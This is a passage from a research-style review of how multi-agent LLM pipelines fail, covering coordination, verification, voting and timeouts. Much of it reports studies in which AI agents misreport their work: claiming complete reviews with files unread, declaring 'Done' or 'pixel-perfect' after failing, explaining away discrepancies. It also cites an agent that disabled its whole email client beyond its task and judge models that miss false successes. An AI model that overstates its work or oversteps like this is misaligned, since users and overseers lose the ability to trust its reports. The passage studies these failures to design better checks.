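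File ownership can also reduce conflicts by reducing cooperation. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 shared files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. The finished games were poor with every model.

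Giving each agent a separate copy of the files has a similar drawback. It would have prevented the accident with the index, since each agent would have had its own index. But the agents in *CooperBench* had separate copies, so they could not see whether a partner had kept its promise. Agents with separate copies don't have to assume who else is changing a file, but they still need a way to show each other their actual changes so that they don't have to assume what the others have done.

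Most of this evidence is behaviour that researchers noticed in successful runs, and Khatua and colleagues stress that such behaviour was rare. Li and colleagues tested a remedy, a simple set of rules for how agents share information, and report that it substantially improved group decisions across several model families.

### The cost of checking and of distrust

All these remedies take time. Coding agents in *CooperBench* spent up to 20% of their steps on messages without completing more tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code lets users decide when the agent must ask for permission, and that some programmers let it make more decisions alone, partly to save time.

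This is a good argument against constant discussion, but a weaker one against checking the environment state. Checking whether a folder exists takes one command, and in the Gemini CLI case it would have saved all the files. The value of a check also depends on whether the next step can be undone, since the mixed-up commit was recoverable but the overwritten files were gone. A pipeline that can run only a few checks should therefore place them before deletions, payments and other irreversible actions.

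More distrust has a different drawback, which a second Anthropic experiment helps to show. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were simple programs. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. Because the scouts' areas overlapped, a false report would eventually contradict a true one. With more frequent false reports, the Sonnet models' accuracy on route decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

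An instruction to distrust unusual reports might help a weaker model here, but it would do harm in the hidden-profile test, where the one agent with an unusual fact is right and the apparent consensus is wrong. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can fix both problems. It infers this from two separate tests, and one model, Mythos 5, did fairly well on both. Still, the conclusion is a reason not to simply tell every agent in a pipeline to be more sceptical.

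Suppose the collector does report that its request for page two failed, and the analyst, the verifier and the writer reply that the file looks fine to them. All three have looked only at the file, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the file itself. In Anthropic's test, the agent could catch the unreliable source because the scouts' reports overlapped. The invoice pipeline has no such overlap, because only the collector has contacted the invoicing service. The planner can create one by having another agent request page two, which would settle the question regardless of which agent the planner is inclined to trust.

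## How unfinished work comes to be reported as complete

If the planner could rely on the collector's report, it would not need a second agent to request page two. The planner treated a completed step as a finished task, and workers often do the same with their own work. Most have made real progress by the time they treat the task as finished, and many had working tools, unlike the agents that fabricated answers after a tool fault.

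### From performing the steps to declaring the task done

Workers sometimes report unfinished work as complete because they check their actions instead of the outcome. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work across several kinds of devices, analyses runs that agents wrongly declared complete. In 40.9% to 58.0% of these runs, depending on the system tested, the required file, record or scheduled task existed but had the wrong content or settings. The agents had often checked only that the file existed or that a command had returned successfully. The collector would make this mistake if it confirmed that it had saved a file but didn't count the invoices in it.

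A worker may also stop after part of the task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context, and the researchers did not break any tools. But agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a single line unique to a file was enough for it to count as read.

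Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, with about 53% explicitly claiming a complete review and about 27% not mentioning the gap. The mix depended on the model. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and claimed a complete review in 8, whereas Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of 61 and claimed a complete review in the other 36. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

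Some agents treat a narrow test as proof of a broader result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it had to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program. Another agent cut a code checker's output to the line that gave the number of files checked, 236, then reported "All clean". That line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

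In the fourth route, the agent notices a discrepancy and explains it away. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3, using a harness called openJiuwen, failed in a set of 63 difficult command-line tasks. The agent delivered a final report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent had seen something wrong but attributed it to its own test, a problem it believed it had already fixed, or behaviour that existed before it started. In all three, the work later failed a test of the item the agent had dismissed.

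In one of the 45 tasks, the agent had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. It didn't have the reference, so it built its own model of the console for comparison. The agent removed most of the mismatch through genuine repairs. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the design's output, found no difference, and reported a pixel-perfect result. The grading program found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

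Before the agent finished, the harness prompted it to check every requirement again. The agent spent seven more turns rechecking but used the same faulty comparison. The harness sent this prompt in 54 of the 63 tasks, and the prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read. An agent using the same model in a different harness removed the remaining defect and passed.

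### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. A program compared the final environment state with the state each task required, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani then searched the agents' closing messages for phrases they used to claim success, such as "successfully", or to admit failure, such as "unable".

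False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47–48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, which had just 15 false successes. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the environment state. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state independently, so an agent that declares a problem solved may learn that it isn't. Advani considers this explanation plausible but not established, because telecom is the only such domain in the benchmark and also differs from the others in other ways. Another 18% of telecom failures had an ambiguous closing message, but counting them all as false successes would raise the share to only 21%, so the labelling method can't explain the whole gap.

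The second benchmark, AppWorld, has tasks in personal apps for email, payments and music. Some of its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop, so no one has to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a status, 75.8% were recorded as "success". The sample contains only failed runs, so this figure doesn't show how often agents fail. Advani also excluded two agent designs that always record success, as well as runs that ended without a status. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. In a typical false success, the agent made many calls that read data and few or none that changed anything, then declared success.

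*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models that controlled simulated robots. The 30 tasks included solving the Tower of Hanoi and inserting a graphics card. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9%.

These percentages apply only to failed work, but an agent that receives a completion claim doesn't know whether the work failed. It needs to know the share of such claims that are false, which is much lower.

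| Setting | Failures reported as success | Completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 45% | about 11% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 47–48% | about 12% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 3% | about 0.4% |
| RUIBench, Claude Code | 82.1% | 26.0% |
| RUIBench, Codex | 70.9% | 21.8% |

(The last column for tau2-bench follows from Advani's counts if every successful run ended with a claim of success.)

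The number of false completion claims can fall even as the share of failures that end in one rises. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues let Claude Code write short programs for the robot instead of issuing one action at a time. Failures fell from 38 to 22 in 90 episodes, and false claims fell from 27 to 19. But the share of failures that ended in a completion claim rose from 71.1% to 86.4%. That share alone would make the agent look less reliable.

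### Reports on real software work

Benchmark tasks may not resemble the work people give to agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, and identified 16,118 problems that led a developer to object. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message. These figures can't include false reports that the developers believed.

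Yang and colleagues looked more closely at cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. Of 339 inaccurate or unsupported claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The others misdescribed an observation, attributed a result to the wrong piece of work, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

The researchers also took a separate sample of 435 reports, chosen regardless of whether anyone had complained about them. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 37.24% of these reports, and 57 reports had three or more. A single wrong count in an otherwise accurate report was enough to include it, so the 37.24% is not the share of tasks left unfinished. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so other users may see different rates.

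In one case, an agent did genuine work but ended with a false report. It was working on a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a software project. The changes came from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, and the pull request showed conflicts with the main version. The agent merged the two versions, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed (uploaded) the result, and reported "Done".

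The user saw that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent checked which branch the pull request followed and pushed again under that branch's name, but the pull request did not change. It eventually found that it had pushed to the main project instead of the contributor's fork. It then pushed the merged version to the fork and confirmed that the pull request contained the new version and could be merged.

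The merge, the tests and the first push were done, but passing tests could not show whether the result had reached the right destination. The agent reported completion without checking the pull request, which would have shown this.

### Why model judges missed false successes

One way to check an agent's report is to have another model judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five different prompts. The judges read records of tau2-bench runs, and Advani measured whether they gave false successes a higher failure score than real ones.

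The judges' scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.640. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not improve on this.

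Confident language apparently swayed the judges. When Advani compared failures that the agent had reported as successes with failures it had admitted, the judges found the admitted failure more suspicious in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs. But the final message can't be the whole explanation, because hiding it raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640.

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the frequency of words and phrases in a run. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside their training data. That fell to about 0.7 when they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, so they relied partly on vocabulary specific to one domain.

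Two of the paper's comparisons make the judges look worse than they were. The first compares the share of false successes each method finds when it can flag 10% of runs for human review. The classifier found 72% and the best judge found 13%. The published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. On the judge's test set, even a perfect method could have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs.

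In the second comparison, on AppWorld, the best judge scored only 0.54. The judges had to say whether an agent had completed its task, but every test run was a failure, half of them false successes and half admitted failures. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5, so a score near 0.5 doesn't show that judges miss false successes. The tau2-bench result is the only good evidence in the paper that they do.

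Newer models seem to do better if they compare individual claims with the trace. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports with the traces of the work that preceded them, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. A detector built on the same model, with guidance on common kinds of false claims, found 87.0%, and about 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. These results aren't directly comparable with the AUROC scores, because the annotators judged claims against the trace, while Advani used the final environment state. Both the detector and the annotators could miss a false claim that nothing in the trace contradicts.

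### Mistaken claims and knowing ones

A worker may report completion because it has misjudged the state of the work, or it may do so despite having recognised that something is missing. "Recognised" here means only that the worker's behaviour or reasoning shows that it treats the work as incomplete. Most studies of false reports don't try to separate these two cases. Smyth and colleagues, for example, compare a report with the files that reached the agent's context, and state that they make no inference about intent.

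A false report of completion is more likely to be a mistake if the agent did not have the information that contradicted it. In the pull-request case, the agent had not looked at the pull request before it wrote "Done", so the claim was probably a mistake. In the file reviews, the agent's own record showed which files it had read. That makes a mistake harder to excuse, but it doesn't prove that the agent noticed its report didn't match the record.

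A second test is to show the same information to a model that has not done the work. Bai and colleagues did this for 23 of the robot tasks, using only the final camera images that the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex ran on the same underlying model as the judge, so that model could often recognise the failure when it had no history with the task. The working agents usually made their claims without observing again (69.7% of the time for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). This suggests carelessness or a strong expectation of success more than concealment, but doesn't rule concealment out.

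Written reasoning could provide stronger evidence. If an agent notes that page two is missing and then reports that it has all the pages, the claim is hard to call a mistake. The three cases in which Kimi K3 saw a discrepancy are similar to this, but each time the agent had produced an innocent explanation. Advani found something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success in tau2-bench, at 79% of failures. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. A lack of incriminating reasoning is weaker evidence, because models don't always write down what led to their answer.

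In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, three agents had to state whether each attempt had succeeded. They reported failure in 40 of 99 failed attempts and in 2 of 126 successful ones. Simple misperception should produce errors in both directions, so the agents evidently lean towards claiming success. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward responses that sound complete, while honest self-reporting remains harder to measure. But an agent can have this bias without recognising that a particular run has failed.

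A more direct test would be to ask an agent that has claimed a complete review which files it did not read. If it immediately lists them, ignorance is a poor explanation for the claim. Researchers could also vary whether the agent gains anything by reporting completion, while keeping the task the same. The distinction matters less to a planner deciding whether to use the result, because checking the environment state can expose both kinds of false claim.

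### When another agent reads the claim

Most of this evidence concerns single agents that report to a person or a scoring program. It doesn't show how often another agent would act on a false claim.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) come closer to a multi-agent setting in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to shared Discord servers, where the agents could communicate with people and one another. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system state contradicted this. For example, an agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

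In another case, an agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study can't provide a failure rate. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, so these cases show that false reports occur where several agents work, but not what an agent does when it receives one.

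False reports of completion will probably cause more trouble when the reader is an agent, because human readers often see the result for themselves. The user in the pull-request case opened the pull request, and the user with the plugin tried to start it. Of the problems that Tang and colleagues saw resolved, agents corrected 91.49% only after the developer objected and 2.99% on their own initiative. These figures cover all kinds of problems, not only false reports. If an analyst receives "Done" and never opens the pull request, nobody objects.

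Advani's judges tended to accept confident language. An orchestrator is in a similar position, but it may have only the worker's last message to read. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (subagents are workers that an agent starts for part of its own task). They also instructed six models to delegate substantial parts of the file reviews to subagents. This increased the number of files read, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

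An orchestrator may combine completion claims from several workers, and the more claims it combines, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If 12% of claims are false, as in the retail tasks, and errors are independent, at least one of three workers' claims will be false about 32% of the time. The final report may contain only one sentence saying that all the work is complete.

One advantage of an agent reader is that its designer can make it run the same check after every report, even one that looks fine. The low rate in telecom is some evidence that this would help, provided the reader can see the environment. How a verifier decides whether to accept the result is a separate problem.

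### Requiring evidence with each claim

Asking a worker for a fuller account of its work isn't enough. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to report how they had scoped the review, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. The three agents in *CodeActionBench* had a compulsory status field, yet they correctly reported failure in 70.0%, 36.8% and 29.3% of their failed attempts. The status line that worked well for Sethi and colleagues covered a single tool result, whereas these agents had to judge a whole task.

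Accurate evidence can also be irrelevant to whether a task is complete. The agent in the pull-request case could have attached 225 passing tests and a confirmation of its push, and neither would have exposed the mistake. A robot's task can likewise fail even if every grasp succeeds, and Bai and colleagues found that checks on individual actions, such as grasping or placing an object, did little to prevent false claims of completion. Without the checks, 14 of 16 failed episodes ended in a completion claim. The figure was 13 of 16 when the agent received reports of failed actions, and 15 of 20 when the system also retried those actions automatically.

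Yang and colleagues propose that a completion claim identify the exact version of the work, the conditions under which the agent tested it, the record that supports the claim, and anything still unchecked. In this format, the agent would have reported that the plugin started with a stand-in for the real program and that nobody had yet tried it in the real one. The researchers haven't tested whether such reports improve readers' decisions. The format may still help before anyone reads the report, because a worker that has to supply the pull request's current version must first look at the pull request.

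When it assigns the task, the planner should therefore decide what evidence it will require. Otherwise, the worker may choose a test that its result already passes, as the agent with the game console did when it compared different frames. For the invoices, the planner could ask for the itemised page results and the count of distinct invoices suggested earlier. It should get the total directly from the service, since a worker can misreport evidence as easily as completion.

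Strict requirements can make reports too cautious. Yang and colleagues' detector rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. An agent penalised only for false claims could avoid the penalty by withdrawing accurate ones too, so the researchers recommend scoring overcautious reports separately from faithful ones.

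The effort of asking for evidence also has to be weighed against the effort of repairing a false report. Checking the pull request would have taken the agent one step. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes).

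## How wrong results pass the checks and spread

Evidence attached to a completion claim helps only if somebody examines it properly, which in a pipeline is the verifier's job. The verifier usually receives the worker's result and a task description, and sometimes the worker's report or trace. It accepts or rejects the result by comparing it with a standard, such as a set of tests or its own idea of a good answer. An error gets through if the verifier lacks the material that would expose it, or if the wrong result meets the standard.

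### How a verifier goes wrong

Some verifiers check the form of a result but not whether it is correct. Cemri and colleagues found that the verifiers in their traces often made only superficial checks. ChatDev's reviewers, for example, passed a chess program because it compiled. In the invoice pipeline, a verifier would make this mistake if it confirmed only that the file opens and that every row has a date, a customer and an amount.

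Other verifiers check one part of a task thoroughly and treat the whole task as checked. The verifier in the invoice example did this when it checked the sum but not the number of invoices.

A verifier may also rely on the worker's account. If the file arrives with the message "invoices collected", the verifier may assume the file is complete, much as Advani's model judges tended to accept confident closing messages.

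Finally, a verifier can repeat the worker's mistake. Suppose it fetches the invoices from the service again and counts them, but uses the same wrapper that turned the error on page two into an empty list. It will also count 200. Such errors are especially hard to notice because the verifier has done real work and its result looks like independent confirmation.

Repeating the check would not help in any of these cases, because the verifier would use the same material and the same standard again.

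### Insecure code that passed its tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* examines such checks in software security. The researchers gave seven agent frameworks 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known weakness. Four of the frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, use several agents, and three use one. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now fairly old model, and the runs produced 1,030 usable traces.

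Each patch (a proposed change to the code) went through four checks. The first two tested whether the code was valid Python and whether it passed the available functional tests. The third used Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security problems. The fourth scored how easily an attacker might exploit the patch, based on warning signs such as a dangerous command in code that also reads a user's input. If a patch passed the first two checks but failed either of the others, a researcher examined it by hand. The researchers confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of the traces.

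In 48.2% of these failures, the agent had left out a necessary security control. In 30.6% it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in 21.2% its defence was inadequate. In one task, the code built an operating system command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

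The paper reports that reviewing agents did not stop the confirmed failures, but this partly reflects how the researchers selected the cases. A patch whose flaw had been caught by a reviewer and repaired would not have been a silent failure. The 170 cases therefore show that reviewers miss such flaws, but not how many they catch. The true number of silent failures may also be higher, since the researchers examined only patches that one of the two security levels had flagged.

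Similar insecure solutions appeared in different frameworks. The paper suggests that the shared model, the prompts or the tasks may be responsible, and an experiment with only one model can't separate these explanations. If the model is responsible, a reviewer that uses the same model is likely to miss the same weaknesses as the agent that wrote the code.

### How errors add up over several stages

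A simple formula gives an idea of how missed errors affect a whole pipeline. Suppose there are *n* stages, each stage makes an error with probability *e*, and a check after each stage catches and repairs a share *d* of the errors. An error then occurs and survives the check with probability *e*(1 − *d*), so a stage delivers a correct result with probability 1 − *e*(1 − *d*). If the stages are independent and the final result is correct only when every stage is, the probability of a correct final result is

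(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

For five stages that each make an error 5% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Each stage correct | Final result correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77.4% |
| 40% | 97% | 85.9% |
| 80% | 99% | 95.1% |

Without checks, more than one run in five ends with a wrong result, even though each stage is right 95% of the time. Longer pipelines do much worse. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation, also without checks, to steps that are 99% accurate. The final result is correct 90.4% of the time after 10 steps and 36.6% after 100.

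In the formula, a caught error is one that the pipeline also repairs. If the checks could only stop the run, catching 80% of the errors would leave the share of correct results at 77.4%, the same as without checks. The share of runs that deliver a wrong result would fall from 22.6% to about 4%, and about 18% of runs would stop with a warning.

The formula also assumes that checks never spoil correct work. But a verifier may reject a correct result, and the worker may then replace it with a wrong one. If this happened to 1% of the correct results at each check in the 80% case, the share of correct final results would drop from 95.1% to 90.6%.

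The least realistic assumption is that stages fail independently. Some tasks are harder than others, so errors tend to cluster in the same runs and leave more runs error-free than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, all five stages fail together in 5% of runs, and 95% of results are correct without any checks.

Errors shared by a worker and its verifier reduce *d*, and so lower the share of correct final results. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share with the worker, but none of the errors they share. If it shares half of the worker's errors, *d* is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the share of correct final results falls from 95.1% to 85.9%. An operator who estimates *d* by planting random errors could easily miss this, because random errors may not be the ones both models tend to make.

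Once an error has passed a check, other agents may repeat it and make it more convincing. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) placed an error in the instructions of the first agent in a workflow and measured what share of the agents adopted it. In chain workflows, including MetaGPT, the share rose step by step. In the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error when several others mention it. For example, if each of three agents has a 30% chance of convincing a fourth, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%.

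The writer in the invoice pipeline could similarly see $200,000 in messages from the analyst, the verifier and the planner, although all three depend on one incomplete file. But an ordinary mistake may spread less easily than the planted ones, because agents probably trust their instructions more than they trust messages.

### One check at the end or one at every stage

By the same arithmetic, one check at the end does slightly better than five equally good checks along the way. If each check catches and repairs 80% of errors, 95.5% of results end up correct with the single final check, compared with 95.1% with the five. The final check does better because it only has to catch a wrong result once, even when the run contains several errors.

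However, a final check is often worse than an earlier one because it has less information. A verifier that receives only the last file and its total cannot detect that 100 invoices are missing, whereas a check right after the collector could compare the three pages requested with the two received. If the final check caught only 40% of wrong results, 86.4% of final results would be correct. Repairing an error at the end also means redoing the stages that used it.

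Checking every stage takes more work and creates more chances for a false alarm. The checks can also all pass when the combined result is wrong, as in the travel plan whose lodging and transport were each valid but together exceeded the budget. A pipeline therefore still needs a final check against the original request, for the reason Saltzer and colleagues gave for file transfers. Additional checks are most useful just before information is lost, such as before the collector replaces its page results with a two-word report.

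Cemri and colleagues tested whether ChatDev would improve with a check on the overall goal. The original system solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). With revised instructions for the agents' roles, it solved 11 (34.4%). In another version, the agents repeated their work until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved it, which the paper describes as checking the high-level goal. This version solved 13 tasks (40.6%).

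These gains amount to three and five tasks out of 32, so chance could account for much of them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the success rate rose only from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new instructions and to 91.5% with the approval step. The approval step also gave the agents more rounds of work, which may explain part of the improvement. Even in the better version, 19 tasks still failed. The experiments used older models.

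Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, propose checking much more often. They argue that workflow designers wrongly assume each subtask's output is reliable. Designers also assume that an agent needs no information about other subtasks beyond the results its own subtask builds on. For example, one worker might include cancelled invoices when adding up January's, while another leaves them out for February. Each sum is correct for the invoices chosen, but adding the two gives a total that counts cancelled invoices for only one month.

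SeqCV, a system by Yao and colleagues, carries out subtasks one after another, each starting from all the results accepted so far. After each short piece of text, it checks whether several different models consistently support that text. If they don't, it discards the text and divides the subtask into smaller ones. Yao and colleagues report that SeqCV's accuracy is, at best, 30% higher than that of existing agent systems.

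This method suits knowledge that different models share. No model knows from its training how many invoices a company issued last quarter, so agreement between models could not confirm the number. The models might even agree that the file is complete because all 200 rows are valid.

### What the structure of a team changes

The structure of a team determines which agents can check one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

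- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, planning and software repair. All structures had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

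The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text in the traces, how much extra work coordination problems caused. They don't compare how often the teams failed, since single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks and no team could have failed even twice as often.

| Structure | Reported error amplification | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent |
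|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

(The last column follows from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.)

A later paper, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), repeats the misunderstanding. It analyses workers whose results a final agent combines, under assumptions much like those of the formula above. It proves that *n* workers without checks can fail at most *n* times as often as one, and cites the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside this result. But the teams in the main experiment that produced those factors had at most four agents, so under this bound a ratio of failure rates could not have exceeded four.

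Checking reduced factual errors. Centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams made on average 22.7% fewer than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where the agents could compare structured numbers. Independent teams made 4.6% more. An orchestrator helped most with errors in which an agent fails to use information established earlier, as with the planner's figure of 300 invoices. Single agents made such errors at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2%, independent teams at 24.1% and centralised teams at 8.3%.

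Even so, the teams that checked their work completed about as many tasks overall as single agents did, though results varied greatly by task. In financial analysis, the success rate was 63.1% for centralised teams and 34.9% for single agents. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, it was 28.2% for centralised teams and 56.8% for single agents. The game had little work to divide, and the agents used much of their limited budget on messages. A designer should therefore not add agents only to have more checks, since the added coordination can lower the success rate by more than the checks raise it.

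A team's structure might also affect how confident it is in a wrong answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared how well five structures estimated the probabilities of events, using the same model, tools and prompt template. It measured whether events given a probability of 80%, for example, happened about 80% of the time, and how well the estimates separated events that happened from events that didn't. The first measure can reveal overconfidence. But with only 100 questions, no difference between two structures remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

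### Whether voting can replace a check

Independent teams in the study by Kim and colleagues did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting. In the system Patel and colleagues developed at the company Lyzr, five agents carry out each small step by default, and they can run on different models. A program groups answers with the same meaning, and the largest group wins. If the vote is too close, the system adds more agents, up to 13. Patel and colleagues claim that when each agent has a 5% error rate, voting lowers the rate to 0.11% with five agents and to 3.4 errors per million steps with up to 13.

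With five votes, the majority can be wrong only if at least three agents are, which happens in 0.116% of steps if their errors are independent. Patel and colleagues defend the assumption of independence by pointing out that each agent uses a different random seed, a number that varies the model's output. But a new seed doesn't change what the model learned in training or what is in the file it reads.

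Their own measurements show that the errors are not independent. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.4 when they used the same model, and about 0.08 when they used models from different families. The paper also has a formula for correlated errors, which treats the voters as all right or all wrong together in a share of cases equal to the correlation. For agents with a 5% error rate, the formula gives the following numbers of errors per million steps:

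| Number of voters | No correlation | Correlation of 0.08 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | about 1,200 | about 5,100 | about 20,700 |
| 13 | about 1 | about 4,000 | about 20,000 |

Thirteen voters using models from different families would make about 4,000 errors per million steps, over a thousand times the claimed 3.4. Adding more voters would hardly help, because the errors that all voters share would remain. Patel and colleagues conclude that their system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but solving their formula correctly for 13 voters gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

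The system also adds voters only after a close vote. By the paper's calculation, at least four of five voters are wrong in about 30 of every million steps. If they all give the same wrong answer, the vote isn't close and the system accepts that answer. With independent errors, the theory predicts that only about 2% of votes should split three to two or worse, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes in about 11% of steps. Some of these steps, such as deciding where to send a customer's request, may have had several acceptable answers.

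Voting still works well against mistakes that vary from one agent to the next, such as arithmetic slips. Even with a correlation of 0.08, five voters reduce 50,000 errors per million to about 5,100. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all agents share.

The missing page of invoices would produce such an error. Five analysts with the same file would add up the same 200 invoices and agree on $200,000. Voting could help only if it started with the collectors. Even then, if three collectors fetched the invoices separately and page two failed for two of them, the majority vote would select an incomplete file. Comparing the number of invoices in each file with the planner's count of 300 would identify the complete one.

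Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement between agents, checking the evidence, and using human review where the risk is high. They also warn that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system seem more trustworthy. A vote can have this effect if the system passes on only the winning answer. The writer would receive $200,000 as a total confirmed by two of three collectors, with no indication that the third had found another 100 invoices.

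## Why some failures appear only when a timeout expires

Verification and voting can catch errors only in output that arrives. In the variant of the invoice example where the collector never replies, the planner receives neither a wrong total nor an error message, so its only evidence of a failure is the time that has passed since it sent the request.

### Why a missing message produces no event

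A language model produces output only when its harness calls it, usually after a tool returns or a message arrives. If the planner's next call depends on a reply from the collector and that reply never arrives, the harness never makes the call. The analyst in the original example kept working from a false assumption about its 200 invoices, but the planner does nothing until something else, normally a timer, triggers it.

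When the timer runs out, the planner still can't tell whether the collector crashed, is slow, or sent a reply that was lost. It should start a new collector in the first case, keep waiting in the second, and open the file in the third. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the same problem between a harness and the company that runs its model. A model that reasons for a long time without output looks the same on screen as a service that has gone down.

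A reply can also arrive and stay unread. *We Tested the Action, Not the Outcome*, Net Sentinel's first-hand account of four agents on a home network, describes a supervising agent that delegated a task while discussing it with its user. The answer came after 22 minutes, but the supervisor was relying on a scheduled inbox check to pick it up. After 35 minutes, the user had to point this out.

### What a failure detector can promise

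*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if there is no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation may take, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that a group of computers will reach a common decision when even one of them may crash. The difficulty is that the other computers can't tell, however long they wait, whether a silent computer has crashed or is only slow.

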